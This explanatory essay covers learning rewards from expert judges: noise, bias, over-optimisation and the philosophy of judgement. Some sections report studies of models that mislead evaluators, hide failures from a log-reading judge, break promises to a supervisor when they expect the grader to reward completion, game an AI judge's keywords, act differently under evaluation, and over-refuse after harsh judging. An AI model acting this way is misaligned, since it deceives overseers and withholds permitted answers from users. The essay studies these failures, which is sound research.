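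Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined the answers of 530 experts to 580 such questions. Combining the experts' full distributions, weighted by test performance, improved predictions by 65% compared with weighting their medians equally. Combining the distributions with equal weights improved predictions by 46%, so much of the benefit came from asking the experts how uncertain they were. Cooke adds in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status, so choosing experts by eminence can't replace testing them.

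The same approach works for the grasping judge if the designers have a few grasps with known correct scores. She correctly gives the grasp with sums (1, 0) a score of 4, but she gives the grasp with sums (0, 1) a 3 when it is worth 1, which reveals her error. The designers can detect a bias only if a test grasp involves the feature she misjudges. If her bias could affect any of k features, they need k test grasps whose feature sums are linearly independent.

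However, k such grasps with exactly known scores would be enough to calculate the correct weights without the judge. Test questions save effort only when her error is simpler than the reward function she is helping to find. For example, she might score every grasp too high by the same amount, or have one bad habit that somebody already suspects.

The cases with known answers also tend to be easy. Everyone can tell that a dropped box is a failure, but a judge who marks it correctly may still misjudge two firm grasps that differ slightly. Similarly, pathologists are far more consistent about invasive cancer than about atypia. Having another expert write the answers doesn't help, because the test would then measure only whether the two experts agree.

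### Learning from tasks with known rewards

A learner can use known answers to work out how a person's behaviour relates to what she wants, not just to check whether she is right. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) collect behaviour on many tasks whose reward functions are known. The behaviour can be clumsy, or consist of gestures not meant to accomplish the task. One neural network condenses a few recordings into a description of the task, and a second uses this description to predict the reward of any state. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and known rewards. The two networks can then infer the unknown reward of a new task from the behaviour someone shows for it.

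The method works without a theory of how people make mistakes. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, its predictions become as accurate as the behaviour allows. It performed close to the maximum possible on an earlier test of learning from flawed behaviour, and it also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks.

This guarantee requires behaviour on the new task to come from the same distribution as behaviour in the training data. Schwarzer and colleagues didn't study scores, but the same approach could apply to them. If the grasping judge added 2 to the weight of smoothness on every task with a known reward, a learner could learn to subtract 2. If she then weighted smoothness correctly on a task she knew better, the learner would still subtract 2, leaving the weight 2 too low. Designers can't detect this error without knowing the new task's reward. Known rewards are also easiest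 to find in simulators and simple games, where an expert may judge differently from how she judges real work.

### Corrupted reward signals

The same difficulty arises when the signal comes from a sensor or a program. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. They model this as

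observed reward = C(state, true reward)

where C is a corruption function that may differ from state to state. For most states C leaves the reward alone, but in the shower it turns any reward into 1.

If the corruption C could be anything, the robot can't learn what to do. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, and every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption hides the change, so the robot receives the same readings in both. A policy that earns a true total of 80 over 100 steps in one world earns 20 in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every policy's worst possible shortfall is at least half as large as that of the worst policy. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes, but it can't tell whether the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

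A robot can provably learn the true reward function if at most q states are corrupt and it can observe each state's reward from other states, either from one known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 1, observations from three states are enough, because at least two must be correct and therefore agree, so the robot can take the majority value.

This suggests a remedy for the robot hand that hovered in front of a ball and appeared to be holding it. If at most one of three camera angles can mislead, the designers can have the judge assess each recording separately, then accept the majority verdict. But Everitt and colleagues say that their limit on corruption suits faulty sensors better than faulty evaluators. A judge who overvalues smooth appearance will make that mistake from every camera angle.

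The table applies each method to that bias.

| Method | Main assumption | Can it reveal the extra weight on smoothness? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same judge again | Her errors vary between occasions | No |
| Estimating accuracy from agreement | Errors are independent and judges beat chance | Only if the other judges don't share it |
| Learning trust and reward together | Reliable experts outnumber reversed ones | Only if most experts don't share it |
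| Truth serum | Judges share background beliefs and see their own views as evidence about others' | No, because she is honest |
| Picking the surprisingly popular answer | Some judges know better and foresee the common mistake | Only if such judges exist |
| Test questions | Somebody knows the answers, and her errors on them carry over | Yes, if a question involves smoothness |
| Tasks with known rewards | She errs in the same way on new tasks | Yes, if smoothness matters in those tasks |
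| Several camera angles | Most angles show the truth | No |

A robot's grasp is easy to test, since anyone can nudge a smooth-looking grasp and see whether the box falls. This shows whether the grip holds, but not how many points a smooth appearance deserves. The psychiatrists who rated replies to fictional people had no such test, and it is a separate question whether those replies have a correct score.

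## What happens when an agent is trained to score well with the judge?

A judge who overrates smooth grasps can still rank most recorded grasps correctly. But an agent trained on her scores searches for whatever scores highest, so its grasps stop resembling the recorded ones. A grasp can score highly because it is good or because she overrates it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

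### Selection on noise

Even an unbiased judge tends to overrate the responses she scores highest, because a lucky error helps a response reach the top. Suppose that a score is the sum of a part that other judges would repeat and independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues' formula for this case then amounts to

expected lead in the repeatable part = reliability × lead in the score

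In Jafari and colleagues' study, a single psychiatrist's ratings had a pooled reliability of about 0.27. If a response scores two standard deviations above average, we should therefore expect only 2 × 0.27 = 0.54 of those standard deviations to reflect what the score reliably measures, and the other 1.46 to be luck.

The highest of 100 scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so picking that response brings an expected real gain of 0.27 × 2.5 ≈ 0.68. Picking from the same 100 responses with a noiseless judge would bring an expected gain of √0.27 × 2.5 ≈ 1.3. Noise removes about half the possible improvement and makes the winner look better than it is. But it doesn't make further selection harmful, because under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality.

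Noise in a judge's scores does more damage once a reward model has been fitted to them. The regression on the noisy grasping judge's scores gave weights of 4.17 and 0.67 instead of 4 and 1. These errors arose by chance, but they are the same on every attempt, so an agent can exploit them as it would a bias.

### Selection on bias

The judge from the earlier example overvalues smoothness. Their scores fit the weights (4, 3) exactly, but the correct weights are (4, 1). Suppose the robot must give up some grip stability to move more smoothly, so that the squares of the two features always add up to 1. Training starts from a firm, jerky grasp and moves towards the grasp the judge scores highest.

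| Stability and smoothness | Judge's score | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| (0.97, 0.24) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 5.0 | 3.8 |

The grasp improves at first, because a little smoothness helps. It then declines until it is worse than it was at the start. The judge's score rises throughout, so designers who watched only the score would think the grasp was steadily improving.

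An experiment with AI judges shows how strongly training can amplify a bias. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which small language models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. When a judge accepted an isolated wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but the mistake hardly affected its answers to new questions.

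Errors about a whole category did spread to other questions in that category. One judge, set to accept only answers it rated almost certainly correct, rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The model trained on its verdicts then refused to name 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it hadn't forgotten most of them. In a separate test, the researchers changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The refusal rate was 5% when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

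The judge was only slightly unsure about capitals of former states. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, just below the 98% needed for acceptance. But the trained model refused to give most of the capitals in this category that its judge would have accepted. Using a majority vote of five judges did about as much damage, because the judges were unsure about the same category. The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate didn't show the loss. Yue and Vance didn't test human judges, but a surgeon who is slightly too harsh on an unfamiliar technique could plausibly teach a model to avoid it altogether.

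### Beyond the behaviour she has scored

A reward model can also match the judge on everything she has scored and still be wrong about what the agent does next. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better, and the agent then writes answers longer than any the judge has seen. The guarantee for score regression likewise held only within the range of the scored behaviour.

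To measure the effect without paying for huge numbers of human labels, Gao and colleagues let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and used the large one to check the results. The small models' scores kept rising. The large model's score rose and then fell. When optimising meant picking the best of n responses, the large model's score followed

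R = d(α − βd)

where d is the distance between the optimised behaviour and the original behaviour (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how fast it wears off. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using selections from up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

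Larger reward models and more labels reduced the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the "true" reward was the large model's output, so the judge could not be wrong. They acknowledge that this leaves out the possibility that human labellers choose a response that only appears to be what they want.

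### When the judges are fooled

An early example of that problem is the simulated hand that only seemed to hold a ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on non-experts' choices between pairs of short clips, and needed feedback on only about 0.1% of the agents' behaviour. Predicting the judges' choices more accurately wouldn't have fixed the hand, because the judges did approve of it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. They could do this only because somebody had noticed that the hand was empty.

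Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), measured how training a model on human approval affects how accurately people judge its output. In one task, 35 experienced readers saw a model's answer to a question about a long story, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

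| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models became hardly any more accurate. In the first reading test, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead of approval, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

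The experiment is seriously flawed as evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models never saw the story in the reading task. The model being trained saw so little of the story that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Since it could hardly learn to answer correctly, it is unsurprising that it learned to be persuasive. When they restored the text and used a newer language model, accuracy in one of the two reading tests rose from 49% to 72%.

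Wen and colleagues argue that the missing text is realistic, because hurried evaluators can't check a long document either. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The error rates in the table therefore show what can happen when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens when the reward model can see the relevant material.

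### Judges who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. Their judge sees only some of what the agent did and forms a belief about the rest. Her score is then an average over everything that might have happened:

judge's score = Σ (probability she gives to a run) × (return of that run)

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the judge reads the log. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a failed installation is worth −1 if the error message is visible and −3 if it is hidden, and that not trying is worth 0. If the log shows nothing, the judge can't tell whether the assistant didn't try or failed and hid the message. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it hid a failure, she scores the empty log at 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. That is higher than the −1 for a visible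 failure, so training favours hiding the message. If she puts the chance above one in three, the empty log scores below −1 and training favours leaving the message visible.

A judge can also be too suspicious. If she assumes that any work missing from the log wasn't done, she will push the assistant to fill the log with detail she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

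They prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their setting. Suppose the agent's policy gets the best score and the truly best policy scores lower. Compared with the truly best policy, the agent must then make the judge overestimate it more (deceptive inflation) or accept a worse result so that she underestimates it less (overjustification). The agent needn't intend either, because both definitions concern only the judge's errors and the results.

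A learner can correct for some of this if it is given the judge's beliefs. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, but training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the judgements in that case didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy. A real judge's beliefs are much harder to know, so Lang and Forré later proposed modelling only her beliefs about the features she cares about.

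### Learning what the grader rewards

Training may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that. This is hard to detect, because such a model behaves exactly like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader and the developers. The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted.

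Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool on a programming task that it couldn't finish without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, and a second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also ran 14 coding tests on harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence rose over four stages of training, while results for conflicts between users, developers and the law changed little.

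Højmark and colleagues note that this was a single training run and that most of the tasks were short. The invented documents may also have had side effects. The grader was a program, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn a human expert's tastes in the same way.

If a model did, the expert's scores would be less useful even if they were perfectly accurate. She could watch the late version keep its promise and correctly give it a high score for honesty, but that score would be poor evidence of what the model does when it expects a different grader, or none.

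### Asking for fresh judgements

The most direct remedy for an agent that has left the scored range is to score its new behaviour and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If designers split the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with new labels for each, the final score rises by

βd log k

Four rounds add 1.39βd, and the next four add only 0.69βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. Adding rounds doesn't change the α term in this calculation, so fresh labels don't recover what the agent loses through selection on noise.

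Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, again using a larger reward model as the judge. Over-optimisation decreased over the rounds, and keeping all the earlier judgements worked much better than using only the latest. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

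These results concern errors in the reward model, since the simulated judge was right by definition. New scores from the judge who overvalues smoothness would confirm the weights (4, 3) in every round. The people judging the hand would have kept approving until somebody changed the picture they were shown.

### Penalising uncertainty

Designers can also make the agent avoid behaviour that the reward model knows little about. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a simple version of this for picking the best of many responses:

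penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets how cautious to be. This works if the uncertainty is low for typical responses and high for strange ones. However, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out, an ordinary reward model gives a single number with no principled measure of uncertainty. They propose predicting a whole distribution of rewards r and training the agent on

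−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

which is close to the average reward when β is large and close to the worst case when β is small. (This β is a different constant from the one in the over-optimisation curves.) Suppose that two reward models give a response 4 and 8, and both give another response 5.5. The first has the higher average, 6, but with β = 2 its penalised reward is 5.13, so the agent picks the second.

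The penalty depends on the reward models disagreeing, and a bias in the judge's scores does not make them disagree. Reward models fitted to different samples of the biased grasping judge's scores would all arrive at (4, 3), so the agent would receive no penalty for pursuing smoothness.

A common safeguard penalises the agent for moving away from its original behaviour, but Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect as stopping training early. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on recorded data made models exploit the reward model more when they later learned from their own attempts.

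### More time, or help from an AI

Wen and colleagues' reading task suggests that time matters. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers, while evaluators who had three minutes were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the training. But more time only helps if the judge has something to check, and another hour of watching the video of the hand wouldn't have shown what was behind it.

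An AI assistant can do some of the checking, but the judge then has to know when to believe it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who checked facts. When the AI had little confidence in its verdict, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time and the AI 60%. Showing people a debate, or search results alone, didn't help them when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong, so they may have ignored what they were shown. Help that steered people more strongly towards an answer also misled them more. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise concludes from two studies that judges who know an AI is usually, but not always, right are hard to help.

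Experts also miss errors in AI judges' output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from a panel of AI judges whose output contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. They seldom changed their own ratings in response to the AI, which limited both the harm from the errors they missed and the benefit from good advice.

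Correcting an AI judge against experts' labels also has limits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that learned, without any hint, to raise its score by imitating keywords its AI judge responded to, instead of becoming more precise. The researchers rewrote a code-quality judge's instructions in six rounds, checking it against 54 expert-labelled collections of code, but this didn't solve the problem. In another case, tuning a judge on ten examples produced one that fitted those ten and not human judgement in general.

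### Judging by later results

A judge who scores behaviour as soon as she sees it has to guess its consequences, and an agent can raise its score by making her too optimistic about them. *RLHS* (2025) applies this reasoning to chatbots that advise customers. If customers rate the conversation while they are still pleased with the advice, training can favour a chatbot that raises their expectations. The paper proposes that customers, or a language model standing in for them, see the results of their decision before giving a rating.

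Rating advice after its result is known removes the need to guess that result, but it creates a different bias. The anaesthetists who reviewed identical care judged it more harshly when the patient's injury was permanent, and a customer may likewise rate good advice poorly because of bad luck. Real results can also take months to arrive, so *RLHS* simulates them. The rating then depends on the simulator's forecast instead of the rater's, and training can reward advice that turns out well only in the simulation.

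## Does the expert detect good behaviour or define it?

The judges who approved of the simulated hand were mistaken, because it only appeared to hold a ball. A painter who learns from a client's reactions to paint portraits she likes hasn't fooled her, since the aim was to please her. Both learners pursue a judge's approval, and the same regression could fit a reward function to either judge's scores. But approval of the hand is only evidence that it holds the ball, and that evidence can be wrong, whereas the client's approval may be what makes a portrait good for her. An expert who scores a surgical stitch or a therapist's reply could be detecting good behaviour, defining it, or doing some of both.

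### Which way the explanation runs

Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro* raises a similar question about piety. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others. Socrates thinks the gods love these actions because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the actions are pious because the gods love them. Comparing the pious actions with the actions the gods love can't settle the dispute, because they are the same actions.

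The philosopher Crispin Wright turned this into a general question about judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* gives Wright's starting point, the "basic equation", as

x is F ↔ S judges that x is F, under certain conditions

where x is a thing, F is a quality and S is a judge. If F is "square", the judge tracks a fact that doesn't depend on her, and she can be wrong even in the best conditions. If F is "red", her judgement in the best conditions may fix the truth, so that there is nothing further for her to be wrong about. Qualities that depend on people's reactions in this way are response-dependent, a term the philosopher Mark Johnston coined in 1989.

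Even where judgement determines what is true, a judgement made under poor conditions can be wrong. Wright's conditions for judging colour include an attentive observer with normal eyesight and the light found outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day, so someone who calls a coat black in a dark room can still be mistaken. The conditions must also be specific. If they were only "whatever makes the judge right", the equation between judgement and truth would hold for any quality.

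An expert who scores grasps for a reward learner might be detecting which grasps are good or defining what a good grasp is. Both readings would fit a judge whose scores matched the quality of every recorded grasp. Haug and colleagues suggest treating an expert's profile of good and bad behaviour as if a ground truth reward function had produced it, but their algorithm runs the same way whether or not such a function exists.

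Good conditions for judging something can also change it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. Switching on the light lets an observer judge its colour, but also makes the chameleon turn green. An expert who examines a language model closely has the same problem if the model behaves better when it detects an evaluation. She can avoid this by judging recordings of ordinary use, because that behaviour is over before she looks at it.

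### The judgement as evidence

An expert can be detecting a fact even when nobody has an outcome to check her against. David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who judged a barrel of wine. Both said it was good, but one noticed a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People ridiculed them both until somebody emptied the barrel and found an old key on a leather thong. Hume points out that the men's palates would have been just as fine if the barrel had stayed full, though it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. Designers who have only an expert's scores are in the bystanders' position, and their inability to check the scores isn't evidence that there is no fact for her to detect.

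Psychologists met the same problem when they tried to measure traits such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss how to validate a test when no available criterion fully defines the quality it is meant to measure. They imagine a researcher who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. The test looks at whether patients count the dots in a figure, which may be just as good a sign. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason to treat the rating as the standard for judging the test, because "compulsive rigidity" doesn't mean the impression a patient makes on psychiatrists.

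Their alternative is to look for a pattern across many imperfect measures. In another invented example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test could measure anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does. When a correlation isn't what the researcher expected, however, that result alone can't show whether the fault lies in one of the measures or in the idea of the trait.

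A human judgement can serve as the first standard and later be replaced. People could once judge heat only by touch, and they came to trust mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with it. They then found that different observers agreed closely when reading a thermometer, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. Today, if a thermometer and a hand disagree, we believe the thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl call this the "bootstraps" effect and give intelligence tests as a second example. Psychologists first valued these tests because they agreed with teachers' opinions, and later used them to overrule teachers. That example is less convincing, because a teacher who calls a high-scoring child stupid may mean something the test doesn't measure.

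If sensors on surgical instruments turned out to predict complications better than other surgeons' ratings do, the ratings would become one indicator among several, as touch did for temperature once there were thermometers. But a thermometer can't determine whether a bath is too hot, because that depends on the person bathing.

### The judgement as verdict

No further fact could make the bather's opinion of the bath wrong, and some philosophers have thought the same about judgements of beauty. Hume states their view before qualifying it: "All sentiment is right; because sentiment has a reference to nothing beyond itself". On this view, at most one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact can be true, but a thousand people can feel differently about the same painting without any of them being mistaken.

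Developers of language models sometimes treat their own preferences in this way. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this the extension model, because the people labelling the training data extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback in 2022. The researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about difficult cases, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne argues that under the extension model, developers have no reason to keep a label they think is wrong.

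The InstructGPT labellers were trying to detect what the researchers preferred, not define good behaviour themselves, so they could get it wrong. Similarly, someone who rates whether a joke would offend a particular community is estimating how that community would react. A judge can therefore be mistaken about a standard that depends entirely on human reactions, if those reactions are other people's. Her own score defines good behaviour only if the behaviour is supposed to suit her, or if she has the authority to decide what is good.

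In Coyne's account, an authority's decision differs from evidence because it gives others a reason to act based on who made it, whether or not it is likely to be correct. An individual labeller doesn't gain this authority merely by doing the job, but a representative group might if the developers agreed to be bound by its decisions.

Some AI alignment researchers argue that humans are by definition the source of information about human values. They accept that people answer badly when rushed or confused, but claim that an action can't be in line with human values if nobody would endorse it even after careful deliberation. Critics reply that people often judge a case one way, then disown that judgement when asked about it. They add that if an AI system could predict a review committee's decision, the committee wouldn't need to meet. The researchers answer that people would still have to check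 the predictions.

The committee's purpose also affects whether a prediction can replace it. An accurate prediction is as useful as the verdict itself if the verdict serves as evidence, but it isn't enough if the committee has the authority to decide, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election.

Even a purely personal verdict usually rests on something the judge could be wrong about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is not the most basic thing to learn. Suppose a client rejects a portrait because it makes her look ill, then discovers that the lamp above it is yellow. She will probably want to see the portrait in daylight before deciding. For AI systems with broad roles, the paper proposes replacing preferences with standards suited to the role,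 such as what makes someone a good assistant. An expert who applied those standards could be wrong about whether a behaviour met them.

If the client's approval were all that made a portrait good, a painter could improve the picture by bullying or flattering her into liking it. Anyone who thinks this would not make the picture better has to add a condition about how she reached her verdict.

### The idealised judge

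Hume adds several such conditions. A true judge of art has good sense, notices small differences, has practised, has compared many works, and is free of prejudice. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges. A critic who lacks one of these qualities goes wrong in a recognisable way: without practice her verdict is hesitant, and without comparison she admires trivial beauties. Hume likens faulty critics to a man with a fever, who wouldn't trust his own palate.

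This position lets judgement set the standard while allowing most actual judges to be wrong. The usual objection is that it is circular, because the best works are those that true critics endorse, and true critics are those who endorse the best works (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hume's Aesthetics*). Peter Kivy replied in 1967 that the five qualities identify the critics without reference to their verdicts. But then somebody has to decide whether a critic has made the right comparisons and has good sense, which looks like another question of value. Hume answers that who has these qualities is a question of fact, although people may dispute it.

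That answer works better for some of a judge's qualities than for others. The organisers of a wine competition can count a judge's years of practice, hide the labels, and test her palate by pouring the same wine twice or adding a trace of iron to one glass. They have no similar test for good sense. In ethics, describing a good judge seems to require a moral judgement from the start. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore places moral values in neither of Wright's groups, which are qualities like shape and qualities like colour.

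The key in the barrel shows only that the wine had touched iron and leather, not that a trace of leather makes wine worse. In score regression terms, it confirms that a feature is present but does not establish the feature's weight. Hume hoped that general rules of beauty would silence a bad critic as the key silenced the bystanders, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never gives a clear example of such a rule. A judge of grasps likewise detects how smooth a movement is, which a motion sensor could check, and decides how much smoothness should count towards the score.

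Scholars disagree about whether Hume's true judges are real people or perfect ones. This matters in practice for a reward learner, because a real expert can answer questions, but someone has to guess what a perfect one would say. Training a person's judgement may also change her tastes. After ten years at art school, the client might prefer a portrait she would hate today. Her later verdict would be better informed, but it isn't clear that it would be a better guide to what suits her now.

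### Agents that act on approval

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building an agent around a judge of this kind. For each available action, an approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate the action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. An approval-directed chess program would play the move its overseer would think best instead of the move most likely to win, so it couldn't make use of a brilliant move that he wouldn't recognise. But its failures should be milder. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent acts half-heartedly, whereas an agent with the wrong goal would pursue it energetically.

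The overseer still has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If he always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives onto the bridge. If he rates the detour at 0.995 whether or not the bridge would collapse, because it adds only a few minutes, the agent takes the detour.

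The agent treats the expert's approval as final, but the expert is predicting what will happen to the car and can be wrong. Designers can therefore give an expert the final say while believing that he makes mistakes. Choosing whose judgement the agent must accept does not settle what makes an action good.

Critics of the proposal point out that an agent searching through long enough sequences of actions would find one whose description manipulates the overseer into approving. This is harder if the agent considers one action at a time, or if the overseer is smarter than the process that suggests the actions, although a wide enough search will still find actions he misjudges. Christiano also worried that very long reflection might change the overseer's priorities, and preferred to ask what the overseer would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. Wright similarly chose ordinary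 good conditions, a cloudy noon, over perfect ones.

### Learning values without a correct answer

Other researchers have asked how an AI system could learn values if there is no fixed set of correct ones to find. One argument for this starting point is that values shift with context. For example, it is usually fine to leave a party early, but not if it is for your sister's wedding. Context-dependence alone doesn't rule out correct values, because there can still be a correct answer in each context, just as a firm grip is right for a box and wrong for an egg.

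If there is no correct answer, a learner needs some other way to choose. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms treat some decisions between people as conventions. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last biscuit, and nothing can establish whose enjoyment is greater. Each estimates the ratio of Alice's potential gain to Bob's. If Alice says 2 and Bob says 0.5, they take turns adjusting their estimates until they agree. Alice gets the biscuit if they agree on 1.2, and Bob gets it if they agree on 0.8, but neither result is more correct.

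The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers a single person whose values change over time, and combines the preferences of her past, present and future selves. Suppose that they value two rates of retirement saving as follows:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Equal weights | Future self counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15% | 3 | 6 | 10 | 6.3 | 7.25 |
| Save 10% | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6.7 | 6.0 |

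The best choice depends on how much weight past and future selves get. Pettigrew offers considerations for setting these weights, but no rule. For example, a past self who made sacrifices for a goal deserves more weight, and so does a future self who will still share many of today's beliefs and hopes. If an expert's standards have changed over a long project, the same question arises about how much weight to give her early scores.

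Abram Demski's proposal leaves every judgement open to revision. People first specify several collections of question-answering systems that they expect to do a task safely. Systems drawn from these collections propose new collections and rank one another's proposals. Only the top-ranked fraction goes on to the next round. The process settles when another round changes nothing, but anyone can run more rounds later if values change.

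All three replace the correct answer with a procedure that starts from somebody's judgement: Alice's and Bob's first estimates, the weights on the selves, or the initial view of what is safe. The procedure may not correct a bad starting judgement. Alice and Bob could just as easily agree to rob a bank, because their method takes nobody else into account.

### Telling the readings apart

Three questions help to show whether the expert detects good behaviour in a particular task or defines it. Can she discover that she was wrong, or can she only change her mind? Would she defer to an outcome that contradicted her judgement? Would more information change her verdict?

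A reader's judgement can change without the earlier judgement having been wrong. Hume's example is a reader who may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Coming to prefer Horace doesn't mean discovering that Ovid was bad. A reader who praised a poem after one hurried reading, then noticed that its ornament was empty, was more plausibly wrong the first time.

| | Grasp | Surgical stitch | Therapist's reply | Poem |
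|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can she discover an error? | Yes, if the box falls | Yes, if such stitches tend to leak | Yes, about its effects | Yes, if she misread it |
| Would she defer to an outcome? | Yes | Yes, over many operations | On its effects, but perhaps not on what the patient is owed | Probably not |
| Would information move her? | Yes | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| Best reading | Detects | Mostly detects | Some of each | Idealised judge, then personal taste |

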